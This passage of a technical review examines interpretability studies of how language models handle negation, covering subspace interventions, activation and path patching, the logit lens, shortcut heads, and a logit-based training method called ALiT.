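The first two points are good reasons to require a high IIA on new examples. The third depends on how the swap is calculated. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than that. After rescaling, the swap changes the hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction also passes because the network has only one output, so the example is too simple to show whether the test works.

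The two sides later disagreed less. Geiger, a coauthor of the reply, also became a coauthor of the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the problem seems worst when a subspace overfits a small dataset. They recommend intervening in the residual stream and checking a subspace's role by means other than its effect on the output.

Doan and colleagues largely met the reply's requirements. They trained on hundreds of events, tested on others and obtained high IIAs. Their matching subspace also passed controls that a subspace returning the source's answer would fail. For relative polarity, the controls with matching events don't rule out that the subspace returns the source's answer.

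They intervened in the residual stream, which makes dormant pathways less likely. Their test with random values doesn't rule out dormant pathways, because in the copying network, inserting random values along the misleading direction would ruin the output as much as inserting them into the third unit.

### Hidden states that no sentence produces

Swapping along a direction that the model normally uses can still cause problems if it creates an unnatural combination. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that the hidden states produced by DAS, sparse autoencoders and mean differences all differed measurably from natural ones.

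In their simplest example, one class of inputs has the hidden states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and another has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), whose last entry is negative, while that entry is always 0 or 1 in natural states. The network they construct gives this state the intended label, but only because the state activates a unit that is inactive for every natural input. Steering with a negation direction could succeed for a similar reason.

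Grant and colleagues consider some unnatural states harmless. If later layers ignore the unusual part of a state, the result still shows which information affects the output. Others are harmful if they activate a hidden pathway or change the model's behavior only in contexts the researchers didn't test. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far the altered states are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

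DAS training can include a penalty for differences between each swapped state and the average of natural states that have the same values for the hypothesized variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the swapped states more natural without lowering IIA. In an artificial classification task, training with a version of this penalty alone produced subspaces that worked better on new classes than those from ordinary DAS. But a state close to natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway, so the penalty reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

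Doan and colleagues didn't measure how natural their swapped states were, but they did test different contexts when they used matching and non-matching sources. The relative-polarity subspace failed that test, and a dormant direction could explain the whole pattern. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, (*a*, 0), where *a* is +1 if the answer is T, −1 if it is F and 0 if the events don't match. Later layers choose between T and F according to the sign of the first coordinate plus three times the second. The second coordinate is always 0 in natural states, so it is dormant. A swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71) then gives the score

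2 × *a*(source) − *a*(base)

If the base answer is T, a matching source with answer T gives a score of +1 and a matching source with answer F gives −3, as the hypothesis predicts. Every non-matching source gives −1 and reverses the answer, whatever its polarities. This is nearly what Doan and colleagues observed, although the example contains no relative polarity for non-matching events. The residual stream makes such a pathway less likely, but it is still possible because a narrow set of test sentences can leave some of the stream's directions unused. Grant and colleagues' first recommendation would help to check for such a pathway, since every swap that changes the answer in this example also gives the second coordinate a value that no sentence produces.

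## Tracing negation from the word to the answer

Swapping a subspace can show what a hidden state contains at one place, but not how the information got there or what later layers do with it. Three studies from 2026 follow negation through the network, from the word "not" to the model's answer. They intervene mainly on attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Each head has its own weights, which set how much information it takes from each earlier token.

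### Patching, paths and the logit lens

Activation patching is another name for interchange interventions, usually on the whole output of a layer or head. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of inserting one layer's output for "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that layer carries information about the landmark. The patch can't identify layers that detect what the two prompts share, such as being in English or needing a place name next.

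Patching can also miss parts that matter. Suppose a model has two mechanisms for avoiding a negated answer, either of which is enough on its own. Patching affirmative activations into one of them leaves the answer correct, so each mechanism looks unimportant when tested alone. If the model needs both, patching either one changes the answer.

Patching a head normally affects everything after it, but path patching limits the effect to one route. In the version from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researcher changes one head, holds the other heads at their original values, and records what a chosen later component would have received. A final run uses the recorded values only in that component. This can distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that affects it through another head.

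The logit lens translates activations into words. A model's final step turns the last hidden state into a score, or logit, for each word. The lens applies this step to an earlier hidden state or to the output of a single layer or head. The highest-scoring words are those this vector would make more likely if it went directly to the output, so the lens misses information that only later layers turn into a prediction. It can also fail in early layers. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a version with a trained translation for each layer did.

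### Sensitive to "not" but often wrong

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four formats each, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The affirmative version has "indeed" in place of "not". They compared the logits of two answers, such as "frog" and "dog", in six base models with roughly 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer has the higher logit. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which

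logit(dog) − logit(frog)

is higher for the negated prompt than for the affirmative one. If the difference rises from −6 to −1, the model counts as sensitive but still prefers "frog". The last column of the table gives accuracy on negated prompts after the researchers disabled attention in the later layers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy, late attention disabled |
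|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the high sensitivity that the models have components that process negation correctly. But a model would also pass the sensitivity test if "not" slightly weakened every association with "amphibian". It might even pass without responding to "not" at all, if "indeed" strengthened the association with "frog". Averaging over several possible answers per prompt raised negated accuracy to between 52.8% and 64.2%, so the choice of "dog" and "frog" explains only a small part of the gap.

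Disabling late attention gives stronger evidence. From a chosen layer onward, the researchers let the last token attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no useful information. The change is fairly mild, since heads already place 64% to 80% of their attention on these two tokens on average. The best starting layer was 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Damage alone should have left accuracy near 50%, and a general shift toward answers like "dog" can't explain the gain because accuracy on affirmative prompts hardly changed.

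Some later attention heads therefore seem to promote words associated with "amphibian" even when "not" precedes it. Zhou and colleagues call these shortcut heads. They also tested OLMo-2 at different stages of training. The model was sensitive to negation from early on, but its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then partly recovered and leveled off. The shortcut may therefore form early in training, but it explains only some of the mistakes. Even at the best layer, which the researchers chose using the same prompts, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong.

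Related work examines instructions such as "do not mention the Eiffel Tower". In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) disabled heads one at a time and found that 15 to 20 of them account for at least 80% of a "rebound" that makes the forbidden word more likely. But they measured the rebound against the word's probability after a long stretch of other text, so any recently mentioned word might show the same pattern, with or without "do not". In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) also point out that such instructions differ from negation, since they restrict what a model may write and don't change whether a sentence is true.

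### From "not gas" to "solid"

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two simple ways. In the first, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression, the model makes animals in general more likely and then lowers the scores of amphibians. In the second, construction, it first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which then makes suitable animals more likely. Construction is closer to compositionality, because the model computes a meaning for the negated phrase before choosing an answer.

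Both need information about the "not" to reach the phrase it negates. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could detect negation almost perfectly at the last token of the negated phrase by layer 4. This shows only detection, for which a trace of either "not" or "indeed" would be enough. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) reports a similar early step in the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Attention heads in the encoder's fourth layer appear to move information about negation to later tokens.

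Zhou and colleagues then used modified path patching to find which layers bring the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. They ran the model on a negated prompt it had answered correctly, but replaced the last token's attention outputs in a few neighboring layers with those from the affirmative prompt. They kept the attention weights of the other layers fixed and counted how often the preferred answer reversed. Patching around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B had the largest effect. Disabling attention there also reduced accuracy, while disabling it around layer 17 raised accuracy, which fits the location of the shortcut heads.

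To find out what these layers contribute, the researchers applied the logit lens to their attention outputs. The promoted words included "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for places not near the ocean. The researchers used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check the ten most promoted words in each of layers 10 to 18. It found at least one word related to the negated meaning in more than 80% of examples. Among the ten most suppressed words in each layer, it found one related to the original concept in more than 30% of examples. Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction matters more.

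The two percentages don't measure the same thing. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so a match for the negated phrase is easier to find among the promoted words. The annotator could also search up to 90 words for each example. Some matches may come from ordinary association, since "gas" makes "solid" more likely even in texts without "not". The same count for the affirmative prompts would show how many matches depend on negation. The peak at layer 14 suggests that at least some do, because patching that layer also changes the answer.

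Even a genuine match may not be the logical result of applying "not". Liquids aren't gases either, and much of the world is in neither Asia nor America. In natural logic, "America" is an alternative to "Asia", not its complement. A model could store a typical alternative for each familiar concept and look it up when it detects negation. This would combine "not" with the concept it negates, but only for concepts with a stored alternative.

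The last step, from "solid" to an answer such as "silver", probably takes place in later feed-forward layers. Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the outputs of these layers into features, and inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts. They found 13 interpretable features across 8 prompts. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". These examples fit construction, but for the other prompts, either the features were uninterpretable or the autoencoders failed to capture the output.

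### When models repeat the answer

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues) starts from questions that models answer correctly and tests how the answers change when the questions are negated. For example, a model that correctly names Madrid as the capital of Spain is asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be an acceptable answer. The benchmark has 105,048 pairs of prompts about facts, fictional worlds and images, and the negated versions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

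The eight models repeated the original answer in 37.4% (Gemma-3-27B) to 71.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) of cases. Two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (52.0%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (39.7%), did no better than the best open one. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

These failures may reflect more than a problem with negation. People rarely ask what "is by no means the capital of India", so a model may answer the more common question instead, as if the negation were a mistake. Removing the ungrammatical or ambiguous questions doesn't make the remaining ones natural.

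The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues find this surprising, since a model that is sure of the answer should also be sure of what to exclude. They also found that each model has favorite answers to negated questions, which they identified separately for each type of question. When the original answer was also a favorite, the model repeated it more often in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark. Part of this pattern may come from how the favorites were identified, because an answer can become the most frequent one through repetition itself. Identifying the favorites from separate questions with other original answers would avoid this problem.

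### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

To trace how a successful change comes about, Yoon and colleagues patched activations between the original and negated prompts, mainly in Gemma-3-12B. They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the new and original answers, and how far a patch moved it back toward its value without negation:

shift = (gap with negation − gap after patch) / (gap with negation − gap without negation)

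If the gap is 3 with negation and −5 without, a patch that reduces it to 1 produces a shift of 2/8, or 25%. Patching the direct route from "not" to the final token produced a shift of only 1.3%. The shift was 15.1% for the route from "not" to words like "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, and 21.9% for the route from those words to the final token in layers 22 to 25. This suggests that negation mostly reaches the end of the prompt indirectly, as Zhou and colleagues also found.

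Yoon and colleagues call the shared shift that "not" causes at the final token the negation signal. It seems to be less important in some models than in Gemma-3-12B. Subtracting it at layer 24 raised the share of original answers from 4.6% to 41.8% in Gemma-3-12B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B, and had no effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 24 is probably too late in Llama, where the effect on the gap was largest at layer 13. Zhou and colleagues located the critical attention around layer 14 of the same model's base version, so the two studies agree closely on where negation acts.

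Yoon and colleagues then describe three changes that follow the signal in Gemma-3-12B:

- Some heads take less information from words such as "Spain", which weakens retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and so support cities in general.
- Neurons in the feed-forward layers promote a particular city, such as "Paris".

The table shows what happened when the researchers returned parts of the negated run to their values from the original run. The middle columns give changes in natural log-probability, where +1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

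| Part returned to its original value | Original answer | New answer | Shift | Shift for random parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head's input from words like "Spain" | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% | not given |
| Five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Five heads and 256 neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% | 2.2% |

The selected heads and neurons clearly matter, but there is less evidence that retrieval is weakened. The most direct test, in the first row, shows a tiny effect. Restoring the whole output of the five heads has a large effect, but it also changes what they take from all the other words.

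The neurons promote a new answer, but much of their effect is suppression. When the researchers doubled the change that negation causes in them, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the new answer fell by 1.06. Within a category, the neurons' outputs tend to favor the same few candidates, even when the original answers differ. Yoon and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to find a subspace for the preference among candidates. In this subspace, negation moved the hidden states within each category in a similar direction, toward the model's preferred answer.

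If this account is correct, the model can avoid "Madrid" without applying "not" to it. It retrieves less information about Spain, still represents that the answer should be a city, and outputs a default city. This works for most questions because nearly every city is a correct answer, but it can't reliably exclude the default city when that is the answer to the question without "not".

The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. One head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Yoon and colleagues tried to correct failures by strengthening the changes. When they removed the information that five suppression heads take from these words, the model still gave its original answer in 94.9% of cases. Doubling the neurons' changes lowered that share to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to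 57.6%. Changing random parts of the model had almost no effect. Weak correction therefore explains many of the failures, but not most of them.

It is also unclear why confident answers are harder to change. The retrieval heads did not support the original answer more strongly in failures in any of the four models tested, so stronger support does not explain the pattern. In Gemma-3-4B, the support was weaker in failures.

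### Training on an exaggerated negation

Yoon and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It exaggerates the change that negation already makes to the model's logits:

target = original logits + *β* × (negated logits − original logits)

The factor *β* starts at 1, which leaves the model's response to the negated prompt unchanged. It increases until another word's logit exceeds the original answer's by as much as the original answer led the next-highest word without negation. Suppose "Madrid" and "Paris" have logits of 10 and 6 in the original prompt and 8 and 7 in the negated one. "Madrid" originally led by 4, so "Paris" must now lead by 4. This happens at *β* = 8/3, where the target logits are about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". A larger original lead therefore requires a larger correction. The training also penalizes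 changes to the model's answers to prompts without negation.

The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B on questions from the PopQA benchmark and tested it on new PopQA questions and the other five benchmarks. They compared ALiT with supervised fine-tuning on specified alternatives, unlikelihood training (which only penalizes the original answer), and direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains the model to prefer an alternative over the original answer). In each cell, the first percentage is for PopQA and the second for the other benchmarks. Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one in each category.

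| Method | Answer changed | New answer of the right type | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1 / 46.9 | 99.7 / 96.6 | 90.9 / 80.1 |
| ALiT | 96.6 / 85.0 | 99.9 / 97.6 | 86.5 / 76.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 / 86.5 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 8.0 / 39.1 |
| Unlikelihood training | 100.0 / 89.4 | 54.0 / 57.7 | 75.2 / 84.5 |
| DPO | 100.0 / 99.2 | 42.8 / 52.6 | 73.6 / 83.7 |

ALiT is the only method that made repetition much rarer without making the model give answers of the wrong type or nearly always the same answer. The model's average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. The drop in repetition supports one part of the diagnosis, that the model's own response to "not" points in a useful direction but is too weak. It doesn't confirm the roles of particular heads and neurons, because ALiT uses only the logits.

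It is also unclear how well ALiT handles the favorite answer. The paper reports that the model changed its answer 40.2% of the time when the original answer was the favorite and 67.1% of the time otherwise, up from 34.2% and 53.2%. But both new figures are lower than ALiT's overall rates of 96.6% and 85.0%, so they can't have been calculated from the same questions with the same weighting.

### Negation heads in GPT-2

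Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for negation heads in GPT-2 Small, using 12,000 pairs of sentences. Patching had the largest effect in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12 layers, while randomly chosen heads had little effect when disabled. They measured the effect with the score

log *p*(target | affirmative text) − log *p*(target | negated text)

and counted positive values as failures. For sentences about capitals, this gives a failure rate of 100%. But if the target is "Paris" after "The capital of France is", a positive score means that adding "not" makes "Paris" less likely, which is the right response. The average score of 2.04 would mean that its probability falls to about an eighth.

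The patching results are also puzzling. For the most important heads, inserting affirmative activations into the negated run moved the score further above zero, when it should have made the two runs more alike and brought the score closer to zero. On a separate set of natural sentences, disabling the heads lowered the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755, whereas it raised the score on the main dataset. The study shows that these heads affect GPT-2's predictions in negated sentences, but provides little evidence that they compute negation.

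### A built meaning or a favorite answer

The two larger studies agree that information about "not" first moves to nearby words and reaches the end of the prompt in the middle layers. They also agree that a direction common to many prompts marks negation, and that the model lowers the original answer and raises others. They disagree about what raises the other answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a representation of the negated meaning, while Yoon and colleagues attribute it to general support for the answer's category plus a preference for certain candidates.

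Differences between the prompts could explain much of this disagreement. "Gas" has familiar alternatives, "solid" and "liquid", that a model can use to construct a meaning for "not gas". "Not the capital of Spain" has no such opposite and only excludes Madrid, which the prompt doesn't mention. A model might construct a negated meaning when familiar alternatives exist and otherwise rely on a default answer.

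The two accounts may also describe the same process. If a model's default place outside Asia is America, the annotator in the first study would count "America" as evidence of a constructed meaning. To separate the accounts, researchers could keep the category fixed and vary what is negated, as in "a city that is not in Asia", "not in Europe" and "not in America". If the model constructs the meaning, the words it promotes should change with the continent. If it relies on a fixed default, it would promote the same word for all three phrases and be wrong for one of them.

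A difference between two logits can't distinguish promotion from suppression. Suppose "frog" has a logit of 5 and "dog" has 2. Lowering "frog" by 4 and raising "dog" by 4 both put "dog" ahead by 1. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer separately. Yoon and colleagues report separate log-probabilities, which only partly solve the problem. If "Madrid" has a probability of 90% and "Paris" 1%, lowering only the logit of "Madrid" by 4 raises the probability of "Paris" to 8.6%. Their table therefore can't show how much of the new answer's gain comes from promotion. Changes in the raw logits would be more informative.

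Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to separate shortcut heads that compete with negation, whereas Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. Both explanations could describe the same heads. A head that still takes information from "Spain" after a "not" promotes an associated answer, as a shortcut head does, because negation hasn't reduced its attention enough. Disabling late attention while the model answers the questions about capitals would show whether the shortcut heads cause those repetitions too.

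The two studies disagree about whether the models process negation as people do. Zhou and colleagues cite neuroscience research as evidence that people build negated meanings, which would make the models similar to people. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people first retrieve the original meaning and use it to work out what to exclude, which they think the models don't do. Both cite a 2024 paper by Zuanazzi and colleagues; according to its title, negation "mitigates rather than inverts" the neural representations of adjectives. Neither study compared people and models on its own prompts, so the resemblance is uncertain.

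A further limit concerns how the negation and its content combine. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time can miss interactions between two places. The product of polarities is a simple example. Suppose one location stores *p* and another stores *q*, both +1 in the original run. The output might be their product or the plain sum *p* + *q* − 1:

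| Patch | *p* | *q* | Output if *p* × *q* | Output if *p* + *q* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| first location | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| second location | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| both locations | −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 |

Only the last row separates a model that combines the two values from one that adds up their effects. Kadu and colleagues found only a small interaction in a GPT-2 Small circuit that names the recipient of an object. Changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by 2.6% of its typical size. The interaction should be much larger in a circuit that applies "not" to some content. Yoon and colleagues patched heads and neurons together, and the combined shift was 35.2%, less than the 46.1% sum of the separate shifts. But neither set carries only the negation or only the content. A direct test would patch the signal for "not" and the word it negates separately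 and then together, as Doan and colleagues did with their subspaces for matching and polarity.
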